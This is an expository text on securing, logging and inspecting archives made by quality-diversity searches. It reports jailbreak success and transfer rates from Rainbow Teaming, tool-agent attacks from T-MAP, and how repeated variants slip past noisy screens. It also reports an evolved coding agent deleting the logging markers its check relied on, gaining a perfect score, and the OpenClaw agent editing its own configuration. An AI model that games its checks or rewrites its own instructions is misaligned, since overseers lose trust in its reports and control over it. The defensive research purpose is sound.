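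The final archive is only a small part of what a run produces. With the usual batch of 16 prompts, 2,000 iterations generate about 32,000 candidates, and the Target answers most of them. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest taking extra prompts from earlier checkpoints, which are saved copies of the archive, and estimate that this could make the dataset about ten times larger. A checkpoint can therefore still contain prompts that were later replaced, and an operator who restricts access only to the final archive leaves those copies exposed.

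### What a 92% success rate means

When Rainbow Teaming attacked Llama 2-chat 7B or Llama 3-Instruct 8B for 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the resulting archive drew unsafe answers from that model. The figure was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. GPT-4 judged which answers were unsafe, and it agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with one another. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 were no safer, as at least 90% of attacks succeeded against them. A system prompt that stressed safety cut the success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B from 92% to 51%, but it also made the model refuse some harmless questions.

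These rates do not measure how serious the harm is, because an insult and a workable plan for a violent crime would each count as one success. GPT-4's instructions defined unsafe content as language on any of ten topics that could be considered offensive, harmful, illegal or inappropriate.

A stricter test gave much lower success rates. Samvelyan and colleagues used the method to target 100 specific harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They produced ten prompts for each request and tried each prompt four times. Only 8 of the 1,000 prompts succeeded according to JailbreakBench's own classifier, covering 7 of the 100 requests. According to Llama Guard, 66 succeeded, covering 41 requests. An older automatic method called PAIR did worse by either classifier. An archive with a 92% success rate may therefore contain few prompts that extract a particular dangerous answer.

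Samvelyan and colleagues argue that the method's heavy computing needs make misuse less likely. One run took about two days on a cluster with at least 128 high-end processors. But anyone who copies a finished archive doesn't need to run the search.

### Why an archive endangers other models

The prompts often work on models that the search never attacked. Samvelyan and colleagues tested three archives for each of four original targets on the other models, again allowing four tries per prompt. The table shows the share of prompts that drew an answer that Llama Guard judged unsafe.

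| Archive built against | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.41 |

On average, an archive kept about half its success rate on another model, but results for individual pairs ranged from 0.01 to 0.93. Attacks usually transferred better from a safer model to a less safe one than in the other direction. Nearly two thirds of the prompts that worked on Llama 2 also worked on Mistral, but prompts that worked on Mistral almost never worked on Llama 2. Shared ancestry predicted transfer poorly. The archive for Vicuna, a modified Llama 2, worked far better on Mistral than on Llama 2.

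The last column matters most for security. Anyone can download Llama 3-Instruct 8B and attack it without a company noticing or cutting off access. About 66% of the prompts found that way also worked on GPT-4o, a commercial model that OpenAI ran on its own servers. An archive built against an open model may therefore be a ready-made set of attacks on a closed one. A well-defended target does not make an archive safer to hold, because the attacks that get through are the ones most likely to work elsewhere.

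Nor does training the target to resist the prompts protect other companies' models, and those companies may not know that the prompts exist.

### Training a model on its own archive

The main reason to build such an archive is to make the target model safer. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, producing 15 archives with 1,500 prompts in total. They used 12 archives for training and held back 3 for testing. A larger Llama model wrote a safe refusal for each training prompt. They then trained the 7B model a little further (fine-tuned it) on these pairs of prompts and refusals.

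Before the training, 92% of the 300 held-back prompts worked. Afterwards, 0.3% did, or about one prompt. By Llama Guard's verdicts, the success rate fell from 95% to 0.7%. The success rate of PAIR's attacks also fell, from 14% to zero. The model's scores on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test each dropped by less than one percentage point.

The held-back prompts came from the same search as the training prompts, so they were an easy test. When Samvelyan and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming again on the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded, far below the original 92% but far above the 0.3% for the held-back prompts. The model had learned to resist the kinds of attack in the old archives, and the new search found others. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of search and training to help more, but they did not run any. Each round would also produce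 another archive that needs protection.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on Llama 3, lists Rainbow Teaming among the techniques used to generate extra adversarial prompts for safety training. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), adds that Meta also used the method to evaluate the models. Meta combined adversarial prompts with "borderline" prompts, which resemble attacks but deserve a helpful answer, to keep the models from learning to refuse too much. The Llama 3 report's passage on Rainbow Teaming doesn't give the number of prompts or explain how Meta stored them, so it can't serve as a model for handling an archive.

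### Bigger archives and trained attackers

Rainbow Teaming keeps one prompt per cell, which limits how many a thief could take. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removes that limit. A classifier estimates the probability that the Target's answer is unsafe. If this score is above 0.6, the search adds the new prompt to its cell, along with the answer and the score, and keeps the prompts already there. Against Ministral 8B, the archives grew to an average of 10,418 prompts in 1,000 iterations, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

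This changes the risk in two ways. There is about a hundred times as much to protect and inspect, and the threshold keeps out new prompts that the classifier rates as harmless. A Rainbow Teaming grid can contain failed attacks that were stored only because their cell was empty, whereas almost every prompt in a RainbowPlus archive has already produced an answer that the classifier rated as probably unsafe.

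Dang and colleagues also report much higher success rates for their method than for Rainbow Teaming, such as 95.6% against 54.4% on Ministral 8B with one set of starting prompts. This comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because Rainbow Teaming did much worse in their tests than the 90% or more that Samvelyan and colleagues reported, although the target models were different. The growth in the archive follows from the storage rule and does not depend on this comparison.

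Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, went further and trained models to write the attacks. Their system trains several attackers, each responsible for certain attack styles. At each step an attacker receives a risk category *c* and a style *s* and either writes a prompt *x* or learns from a stored one. Its reward is

r(c, s, x) = E[p(c | x, y) · p(s | x) · r(x, y)],

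where *y* is the Target's answer, p(c | x, y) is the estimated probability that the answer falls in the requested category, p(s | x) is the estimated probability that the prompt uses the requested style, and r(x, y) is how toxic a classifier considers the result. E is the average over the answers that the Target might give. Suppose the three numbers are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 for a single answer. The reward is then 0.36, so a toxic answer earns little if the attacker used the wrong style.

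The attackers also share a grid in which every cell holds many prompts. When a cell is full, a new prompt replaces the least toxic one if it scores higher. Against three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the method filled 97% to 99% of the cells, while the best competing method filled 75% to 81%.

When it finishes, the system returns both the grid and the trained attackers. Deleting the grid would not remove the danger, because the attackers can write new prompts on request. They are also easy to copy and run, since Wang and colleagues built them from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. An operator would have to treat the attackers as harmful members too, although they occupy no cell. This is an inference from what the system returns, and Wang and colleagues do not discuss it as a storage problem.

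### Species instead of a fixed grid

A fixed grid can hold only the kinds of attack its designer thought of. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) describes ToxSearch-S, a system that lets the kinds emerge during the search by grouping similar prompts into species that evolve in parallel. It measures similarity mostly by the meaning of the prompts and partly by the kinds of toxicity in the answers. Each species keeps at most its 25 highest-scoring prompts, and a reserve pool holds up to 500 prompts that don't yet fit any species.

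If a species stops improving, the system freezes it, keeping its prompts but no longer using them as parents. Shelar and Desell did this to avoid wasting queries on the Target, not for safety. In five runs, the ten most toxic answers had a median score of 0.66, compared with 0.45 for the same search without species.

A follow-up study by Shelar and Desell (2026), *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, compared two ways of forming species. The first groups each species around its best prompt. Prompts that end up too far from it, or that exceed the size limit, go into a separate store and never become parents again. The second links prompts through chains of close neighbors and never deletes any, so old prompts can still become parents unless their species is frozen. Over ten runs of 2,000 evaluations each, neither method reliably found more toxic answers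 than the other.

The study also found that more species did not reliably mean more varied attacks among the top prompts, which is a reason for caution when judging an archive by its number of species. The variety of those prompts declined during the search in every configuration. When the neighbor-linking method used a model of logical entailment to measure similarity, it produced a few large species that mixed unrelated topics. An inspector who read one prompt from such a species could easily miss the other kinds of harm in that species.

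### From harmful answers to harmful actions

*T-MAP* (2026) adapts this kind of search to agents that use tools such as email, Slack, a web browser, a file system and a program that runs code. Its grid has eight risk categories and eight attack styles. Each cell holds a prompt and the agent's *trajectory*, a step-by-step record of its reasoning, actions and the results.

An attack counts as fully successful only if the agent carries out the harmful task with its tools. On average across the five tool environments, 57.8% of the final attacks fully succeeded, compared with 32.5% for a search modeled on Rainbow Teaming. The main target was GPT-5 mini, but the method also worked on larger models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

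The trajectories make the archive more useful to an attacker, who gets a worked example of the harmful task as well as the prompt that starts it. *T-MAP* also builds a separate graph of which tool calls tend to succeed or fail when one follows another, and why. The graph draws on all the search's attempts, including those whose prompts have since been replaced in the grid. Restricting access to the grid alone would leave the graph exposed.

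### Storing the tactic without the request

An archive can also store less than full prompts. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) evolved combinations of general tactics. The grid sorted attacks by strategy, text disguise and length. In place of each harmful request, Mitra used the same generic placeholder, which named no particular crime or weapon. The search filled 36 of the 216 cells, and the stored records list strategies, disguises and scores.

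The placeholder removes much of the most dangerous content, and Mitra reports that the experiments produced and kept no harmful outputs. It also weakens the test, because a model that complies with a vague request might still refuse a specific one. Mitra lists this among the study's limitations. Mitra published the records with the code, even though they still show which tactics worked on which model and an attacker could supply the missing request.

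*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) uses the same six strategies and six disguises, with type of harm as its third axis, but draws its requests from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviors. It replays stored attacks to compare generations of Google's Gemma models. Because the archive contains specific requests, researchers can see which kinds of harm each model will help with, but a leak would give outsiders complete, ready-to-use attacks.

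## What should be recorded about each member?

A MAP-Elites grid shows which member holds each cell now, but not how it got there. In the three-by-three example, robot A disappeared when its grandchild E took its cell. If someone later discovered a dangerous flaw in A's design, the grid would not show that A had existed or that its descendants C and E might have inherited the flaw.

An operator can avoid this by logging every change as it happens. Five kinds of event are enough to reconstruct the grid at any moment:

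- **Proposal:** the search has made a new candidate from named parents.
- **Rejection:** the candidate did not enter the archive, for a stated reason.
- **Insertion:** the candidate entered an empty cell.
- **Replacement:** the candidate took a cell from a named occupant.
- **Removal:** a person or a screen took a member out for some reason other than losing its cell.

No published standard appears to prescribe such a log, and the list is an inference from how the algorithms work. For the seven robots, the log would look like this:

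| Candidate | Parent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | insertion (short, light) |
| B | none | insertion (tall, heavy) |
| C | A | insertion (medium height, light) |
| D | B | rejection: 15 against B's 20 |
| E | C | replacement of A: 60 against 40 |
| F | B | insertion (tall, medium weight) |
| G | F | insertion (medium height and weight) |

Anyone who follows the parent column down from A finds C and then E.

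Each row combines a proposal with its outcome, but the operator should log the two separately and write the proposal before the candidate runs. If a candidate crashes the machine, a proposal without an outcome may be the only trace of it. The log should include rejected candidates because they have usually run too. It should also record removals as a separate type of event, so that a later reader can tell a robot that lost on speed from one that somebody removed as dangerous. If a system keeps several stores, as OpenEvolve does, each entry must also name the store.

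### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues' archive of coding agents, already keeps much of this information. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

The search starts with one coding agent, a small program built around a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The model itself never changes, and only the code around it evolves. Each of the 80 iterations produces one new agent:

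1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Show a second model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and its log from a task it failed. This model proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
3. Have the parent build the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. Test the child on coding tasks.
5. Add the child to the archive if it compiles and can still edit code. Otherwise, discard it.

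Testing is expensive, so step 4 happens in stages. Every child is first tested on 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects. Those that can still edit code get 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two gets another 140, for a total of 200.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on α, the share of tasks it solves, and *n*, the number of its children that can still edit code. Its weight is

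w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

and its probability of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A newcomer that solves only 20% and has no children has a weight of about 0.047. If these were the only two agents, the search would pick the weaker one about 32% of the time. Even an agent that solves nothing keeps a small positive weight. The only exception is at the other end, since the search excludes agents with a perfect score. A harmful agent in this archive can therefore nearly always become a parent unless the operator adds a rule against it.

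The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first one. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These figures no longer reflect what coding agents can do. The gains came from mundane changes, such as an editor that replaces selected text instead of the whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and has a model pick the best.

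The archive seems to have mattered. A version that always chose the best agent as parent reached 39.7% on SWE-bench, and one that kept only the latest working agent reached 23.0%. A full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, so few groups can afford to repeat the comparison many times.

Only 51.3% of the agents generated on SWE-bench could still edit code, so the archive left out the rest, although the search had tried to run each one. A complete record of what ran would also need to include the rejected agents.

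Besides using sandboxes, Zhang and colleagues set a strict time limit on each execution and monitored the agents' scores and code changes. They also kept a complete lineage of changes and test results, which they say is auditable and makes rollback possible, meaning a return to an earlier agent to continue from there. Rollback suits this kind of system because changes to the code around a model are usually easier to reverse than changes to the model itself, as Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. But rollback restores only the code, so it can't retrieve a file that an agent has already sent to another computer.

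### An agent that disabled its own check

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the search to fix a fault in the language model. When Claude was given a very long text, it sometimes made up a command and its result, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. To catch this, the agent's code wrote special markers into its log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool.

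Each agent attempted three tasks, each worth up to two points. An agent earned the first point by avoiding imitation and could then earn the second by using tools in every call to the model. The search ran for 150 iterations. One agent honestly earned an average of 1.67 points per task, after agents in its lineage had improved the logging of tool use and tried ways of removing imaginary tool calls from the text.

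Another agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The check then found nothing, even though the model still had the fault. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the functions were visible. Hiding the functions did not prevent it here because the agents could still edit the code that wrote the markers.

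The trick is obvious from the stored code change but could not be detected from the score, which was the highest possible. A log therefore needs to include code changes as well as scores, and the system under search must not be able to write or edit that log. A separate process outside the sandbox can start each agent, carry out its tool calls and record the results in append-only storage. The agent may explain what it was trying to do, as long as the log labels this as the agent's own account. This arrangement is an inference from the experiment, which did not test it.

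The boundary matters more when agents can edit more. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can also rewrite the procedure they use to improve themselves. In these runs, agents built their own persistent memory and performance tracking. Such notes can help the search, but they cannot also serve as the safety record, because an agent that can rewrite them can falsify them. The main experiments did not let agents change parent selection or evaluation, though a preliminary one let them change parent selection. The agents also receive the location of earlier test results, and an operator should make those files read-only.

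Sheth and colleagues describe an incident outside the laboratory in which an AI agent called OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. Its behavior drifted for two weeks before anyone noticed. An outside process that compared the file with the previous day's copy would have revealed the first change within a day.

### One record, field by field

The event log lists what happened and when. A member's record collects everything known about that member. The example below describes a harmless coding agent that has learned to replace a piece of text in a file instead of rewriting the whole file. All the values are invented.

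| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | agent-0024 |
| Content hash | 9f3c…71a1 |
| Parents | agent-0017 |
| Other members read | none |
| Variation step | feature request 0024-R, code change 0024-D |
| Models and prompts | request: model P, version 2, prompt 5; editing: model Q, version 7, prompt 3 |
| Random seed | 70315 |
| Descriptor | two tools; 410 lines of code (measuring script 1.2) |
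| Scores | 4 of 10 tasks, then 17 of 50 (evaluator 3.1); further 140 tasks not run |
| Screen results | malware scan 12: clear; network check 4: clear; human review: not done |
| Access history | evaluator ran it on May 14; reviewer K read it on May 15 |
| Status | active and allowed as a parent since May 14 (admission rule 2) |

A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from the member's content. Two agents with identical code have the same hash but different identifiers, because each identifier refers to one particular birth. The hash lets an operator find exact copies and check whether anyone has altered a file. It does not help find near copies, because changing a single character produces a completely different hash.

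The parents field should list every member that the search formally used to make the child. In the *Hyperagents* system, an agent that is modifying itself can read the whole archive, so it could copy an idea from a member that is not its parent. A family tree would not show that connection, so the record also needs a separate list of the other members that the agent read.

The record should include both the inputs and the outputs of the variation step. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that proposed improvements could see the hidden tests for the task the parent had failed. It could have passed the answers to the agents, which could have written them into their code. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this when they inspected the logs and code changes by hand, a check that required keeping both.

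Model versions matter because an agent's abilities depend on the model it calls. With the same code, the best SWE-bench agent solved 33.0% of 200 tasks on o3-mini and 59.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A stored agent can therefore become more capable without any change to its files, and a safety test covers only the agent and model tested together.

The random seed lets an operator repeat the search's random choices, such as which parent it picked. The seed usually won't reproduce the reply of a language model that runs on another company's servers, so the record must include the reply itself. Sheth and colleagues add that small differences early in an open-ended run can cascade, and that intermediate feedback and internal states are hard to recreate. Rerunning the search is therefore a poor substitute for keeping records.

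The descriptor entry should contain the measurements as well as the resulting cell. If someone later redraws the grid, the operator can re-sort the members without running them, which is safer when some are dangerous programs. If the search assigned the label instead of measuring it, as Rainbow Teaming does, the entry should note that.

Scores need the most care because a zero can mean several things. In *Hyperagents*, an agent that failed a small first test received zero for all the tasks it never attempted. When a run covered two subjects, an agent that failed the first test in one received zeros for the remaining tasks in both. The starting agent scored 0.0 at reviewing research papers because its answers were in the wrong format, so that score is weak evidence of how well the underlying model can review papers. Treating such a zero as evidence that a member lacks a dangerous ability could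 be a serious mistake. The record should distinguish "failed" from "not run" and name the version of the evaluator.

Recording the version of each screen a member passes lets an operator find every member that has passed only the old version when a better one is available. The access history shows who may have seen or copied a member, which matters after a leak. Status should be a series of dated decisions, each naming the person or rule responsible, because overwriting it would destroy the history the log is meant to preserve.

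### Tracking lineages at scale

Eighty coding agents are easy to track, but digital evolution, where researchers let simple programs reproduce and mutate inside a computer, involves far larger numbers. *Analysis of Phylogeny Tracking Algorithms for Serial and Multiprocess Applications* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Dolson, 2024) cites common simulations with about 200 million births a day.

The simplest way to track ancestry is to add one entry per birth, with a link to the parent. Each entry takes a fixed amount of work, but the record keeps growing. If N_t members are born at step t, then after G steps the record contains N_0 + N_1 + … + N_G entries. Assuming 100 bytes per entry, 200 million births a day would add 20 gigabytes a day.

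Most large simulations therefore prune their ancestry records. The program counts each member's living lines of descent. When a member with none dies, the program deletes its entry and then checks its parent in the same way. Every living member keeps its ancestry. Memory use then depends mainly on the number of living members and much less on the length of the run.

In the robot example, pruning would keep A, because C and E descend from it, but it would delete D immediately. That would matter little to a biologist who studies the survivors, but it might matter a lot to a safety reviewer, because a harmful candidate without descendants has still run and someone may have copied it. If one parent produced several such candidates, that would also be a warning about the parent. Once all living members share a common ancestor, the program can also delete everything before that ancestor, including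 any harmful member from which the whole archive descends.

Pruning may also save less space in a niche archive than elsewhere, because it relies on old lineages dying out, as they usually do. Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Dolson point out that extreme pressure for diversity could in theory keep so many lineages alive that the record grows faster than the population. A search that protects every niche applies this kind of pressure, though nobody appears to have measured the effect on such an archive.

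*Phylotrack* (Dolson, Rodriguez-Papa and Moreno, 2024) presents a ready-made tracking library. The search reports each birth and removal to the library, which maintains the family tree. The library prunes the tree by default, but users can switch this off. With pruning on, it needed at most 296 mebibytes of memory to follow a population of 100,000 for about 40 generations, and the simulation handled about 67,000 births per second. The library accepts only one parent per member, so it cannot represent a prompt made from two others. It can also group members by their traits, giving a child the same identifier as its parent if their traits match. If an operator tracked members by descriptor alone, a harmful child could share an identifier with a harmless parent.

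For searches driven by language models, saving memory is a weak reason to prune records. Making and testing 80 agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cost $22,000, or about $275 per agent, and storing a record of each costs almost nothing by comparison. Some searches also need the family tree to evaluate their agents. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, evaluates an agent by how well its descendants perform.

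A central record of ancestry becomes fragile when a search runs on thousands of processors, because one lost message can cut off a large part of the tree. Hereditary stratigraphy stores ancestry in the members instead. Each newborn inherits its parent's list of random markers and adds one of its own. If one member has the list 7, 3, 9, 2 and another has 7, 3, 4, 8, they shared ancestors for the first two generations before their lineages split. A program can estimate the whole tree by comparing many lists.

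This works at large scale. In *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm*, Singhvi, Wagner and colleagues (2025) reconstructed trees for a billion digital organisms in under three hours. The organisms came from simulations with 954 trillion births, and each carried only 64 one-bit markers.

Markers make the record of ancestry less precise. Short markers sometimes match by chance, which makes two members look more closely related than they are. Programs also discard old markers to save space, which blurs the time at which two lineages split. *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* (2024) used 68 markers per organism for a resolution of 33% and 1,239 for a resolution of 1%. *A Guide to Tracking Phylogenies in Parallel and Distributed Agent-based Evolution Models* (Moreno, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024) compares spreading the remaining markers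 evenly over history with keeping more of the recent ones. Even spacing would probably suit an investigator looking for an old harmful ancestor, while keeping more recent markers would help more with a flaw that appeared last week.

Hereditary markers have a more serious weakness when the members are agents. Unlike a list of joint angles, an agent that edits its own code might copy another agent's markers or delete its own, much as one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed its tool markers. Self-modifying agents therefore still need a log that they cannot access.

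### Keeping the log from becoming a second archive

A complete log contains every dangerous thing the search has made, including what the archive rejected or lost. The log of a Rainbow Teaming run would hold hundreds of times as many prompts as the final grid, along with the answers to most of them. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish their full agent logs, with every code change, after removing access keys and other sensitive strings. That seems reasonable for coding agents that showed no harmful behavior, but publishing full Rainbow Teaming logs in the same way would release a large collection of attacks.

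The following measures are ordinary security practices, and their usefulness for a niche archive is inferred. Nobody appears to have published a test of them on one.

An operator can split the log into two stores. One holds the payloads, which are the members' content, code changes, model outputs and written instructions for each variation step. The other holds metadata, such as identifiers, parent links, scores, screen results and dates. Most reviewers can then trace a lineage or count harmful members without opening a payload. The two stores need a link, but an ordinary hash is risky for short prompts because an outsider can confirm a guessed prompt by hashing it and checking for a match. A keyed hash prevents this because nobody can compute it without a secret key.

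Metadata can also help an attacker, as Mitra's published records of successful tactics might. More people can have access to the metadata than to the payloads, but the metadata should not automatically be public.

If the operator encrypts each payload with a separate key, destroying that key makes every encrypted copy of the payload unreadable, including copies on forgotten backups. The metadata survive, so the family tree stays intact. Destroying the key does not help if someone has already saved a decrypted copy.

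Retention limits reduce how much data can be stolen. An operator might delete the payloads of rejected candidates after 90 days but keep their metadata for as long as any descendant is in use. But a limit that is too short destroys evidence before anyone knows they need it. With a one-week limit, for example, the first altered version of the OpenClaw file would have been gone before anyone noticed the drift.

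The search may also read the log. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a model reads an agent's past logs to decide what to change next, so text that a harmful member leaves in its logs could influence later members. The search should receive only the fields it needs, excluding payloads from suspect members.

Stored text can also end up in the training data of future models. Builders of AI benchmarks sometimes put a unique random string in every file and ask developers not to train on any document that contains it. An operator could do the same with payload files. The string belongs in the file but outside the member itself, because inserting it into a prompt or program would change the hash and might change the behavior. It offers no protection if a developer doesn't filter for it or if someone copies a prompt without it. It also makes leaked files easy for both the operator and attackers to find.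 Giving each copy of the archive a different string would show which copy had leaked and make it harder to find all the leaked copies with one search, but developers would have to filter for every string.

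## How can an archive be inspected when it is too large to read?

A person can read the 100 prompts in a Rainbow Teaming grid in an afternoon. The RainbowPlus archives of more than 10,000 prompts would take weeks, and an agent's code takes much longer to read than a prompt. An operator with a large archive has to rely on samples, automatic screens and a sensible choice of what to read first.

No published work appears to describe a full inspection of a niche archive. The evidence in this section comes from tests of safety classifiers and from research on noisy measurements in quality-diversity search. Applying that evidence to harmful members of an archive is an inference, and so are the worked examples.

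### Why a random sample misses harmful members

Random sampling works well when the items resemble one another. If one bad machine makes all of a factory's faulty screws, a single faulty screw in the sample reveals the problem. A niche archive avoids such repetition by design, so a reader who finds one harmful member may learn little about the other cells.

Suppose that 5 of an archive's 100 cells hold harmful members and someone reads 30 cells at random. The chance that all five are among the 70 unread cells is

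(70 × 69 × 68 × 67 × 66) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.16.

The reader therefore finds none of the five about 16% of the time. The chance of finding all five has the same denominator but a numerator of 30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26, which makes it about 0.2%.

Reading more cells improves the chance of finding harmful members only slowly. If an archive has 100 cells and five hold harmful members, an inspector has to read 45 cells at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five. A 95% chance of finding all five requires reading 99 cells, because the one left unread has a 5% chance of being harmful.

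A sample can still give a rough idea of how common harm is, but finding no harmful members is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If eight of the 100 members were harmful, a sample of 30 would include none of them about one time in 20.

### Screening in layers

The alternative is to screen every candidate with a fast classifier, have a stronger model examine only those it flags, and let people decide the cases that remain unclear. Sheth and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for open-ended systems but have not tested it.

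How well screening works depends on how rare harm is. Suppose 1% of 10,000 candidates are harmful. The first screen has a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the harmful candidates, and a *specificity* of 95%, meaning it passes 95% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Harmless** | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

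Only 90 of the 585 flags, or 15%, are correct. An operator who deleted every flagged candidate would lose more than five harmless ones for each harmful one. But the screen has reduced the number of candidates from 10,000 to 585, which a stronger model can examine closely.

The second layer can add more misses. If the stronger model passes on 90% of the harmful candidates it receives and clears 80% of the harmless ones, people have only 180 candidates to read, 81 harmful and 99 harmless. But the number of harmful candidates that nobody reads rises from 10 to 19. Letting the second model clear a candidate only when it is confident would be safer, though it would leave people more to read. People also make mistakes, as when reviewers approved a harmful self-modification (see the section on discarding members).

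Published accuracy figures can mislead because test sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful items than an archive does. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of chatbots that accept speech, compared a language model's safety verdicts with human labels on 500 answers. The model missed 3 of 186 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, often because the topic sounded dangerous, so 81% of its flags were correct. With the same error rates, it would flag about 1,450 of the 10,000 candidates above, and only 7% of those flags would be correct.

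Red-teaming archives have the opposite problem. If 90% of the 10,000 candidates were harmful, the first screen would pass 1,850, and nearly half of those (900) would be harmful. It therefore makes more sense to treat the whole archive as dangerous than to look for its safe members.

Sampling the candidates that passed the screen is a poor way to find the harmful ones it missed. In the table's example, 300 random picks from the 9,415 would contain none of the 10 harmful candidates about 72% of the time. An operator can learn more by mixing known harmful candidates into the queue and counting how many the screen flags. If it flags 45 out of 50, its sensitivity to those kinds of harm is probably near 90%. The test doesn't measure sensitivity to kinds of harm that the operator didn't include.

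### How a search gets past a noisy screen

A search keeps producing new candidates for the same cell, which gives harmful variants repeated chances to pass the screen. Suppose each harmful variant has a 10% chance of passing and the screen's errors are independent. The chance that the screen catches 20 variants in a row is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so there is about an 88% chance that at least one passes, even though nobody designed the search to evade the screen. With seven variants, a pass is already more likely than not.

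A better screen mainly delays the first harmful variant that gets through. If each harmful variant has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 18% after 20 attempts and 87% after 200. Attempt counts this high are realistic, since a typical Rainbow Teaming run generates about 320 candidates per cell.

The archive's rules make the problem worse. The search discards a rejected variant and generates another, but a variant that passes the screen can stay in the archive for the rest of the run. It may also become a parent and pass on whatever traits got it through.

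Independent errors are a strong assumption. A second screen might also pass 10% of harmful candidates on average, but by always detecting nine kinds of harm and always missing a tenth. With this screen, all 20 variants would be rejected in nine cells out of ten and the first would pass in the tenth, so the average chance of a pass would be 10% instead of 88%. Real screens probably fall somewhere between these two cases. The lower average offers little protection in a niche archive, because a search that tries to fill every cell will eventually reach the one where the screen misses the harm.

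Repeated attempts have already distorted measurements in red teaming, though in the other direction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studied attacks on chatbots in which an automatic judge decides whether an answer is harmful. One attack, Best-of-N, randomly alters the characters in a request and can try up to 10,000 times. With so many tries, it often finds a harmless answer that the judge mistakes for a harmful one. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after a correction for the judge's false alarms.

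That attack benefited when a judge mistook harmless answers for harmful ones, whereas the problem for a screened archive is that the screen may mistake harmful members for harmless ones. In both cases, even a small error rate makes at least one such mistake likely over many attempts.

### Lucky elites

Quality-diversity researchers know a version of this problem from robotics. In the three-by-three example, robot E holds its cell with a speed of 60. Suppose another short, light robot really walks at 50, but a sensor glitch records 75. It replaces E and keeps the cell until another short, light robot is measured above 75, either because it really is that fast or because of another measurement error.

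Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, measured the gap between recorded and true scores on four simulated robot tasks, retesting stored members hundreds of times to learn their true scores. Ordinary MAP-Elites generally had the largest gap of the methods they compared. On three of the four tasks, even a version that only generated random robots had more accurate records. They explain that MAP-Elites keeps testing slight variations of a good solution until one gets a lucky result. Similarly, a search that submits 20 variants of a harmful prompt to a noisy screen has 20 chances to get a lucky result.

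Flageat and Cully found that testing every newcomer several times before admitting it worked surprisingly badly in their experiments, apparently because it rejected unsteady early robots that could have served as stepping stones. They conclude that admitting varied solutions and retesting them later is more promising. One of their methods empties the archive after every batch, retests each member once and puts it back according to its average score. Under this rule, if the glitchy robot's next two measurements were 49 and 51, its average would fall to 58 and it would lose its cell to E, which has a score of 60.

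Retesting everything takes many evaluations when the archive is large. Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, instead set aside a quarter of all evaluations for retesting stored members. In each batch of 128 evaluations, the search tests 96 new candidates and retests 32 old ones, favoring those that rank highest in their cells. Each member keeps all its past measurements, so its estimate improves over time. On standard test problems, this method matched or beat the best existing method.

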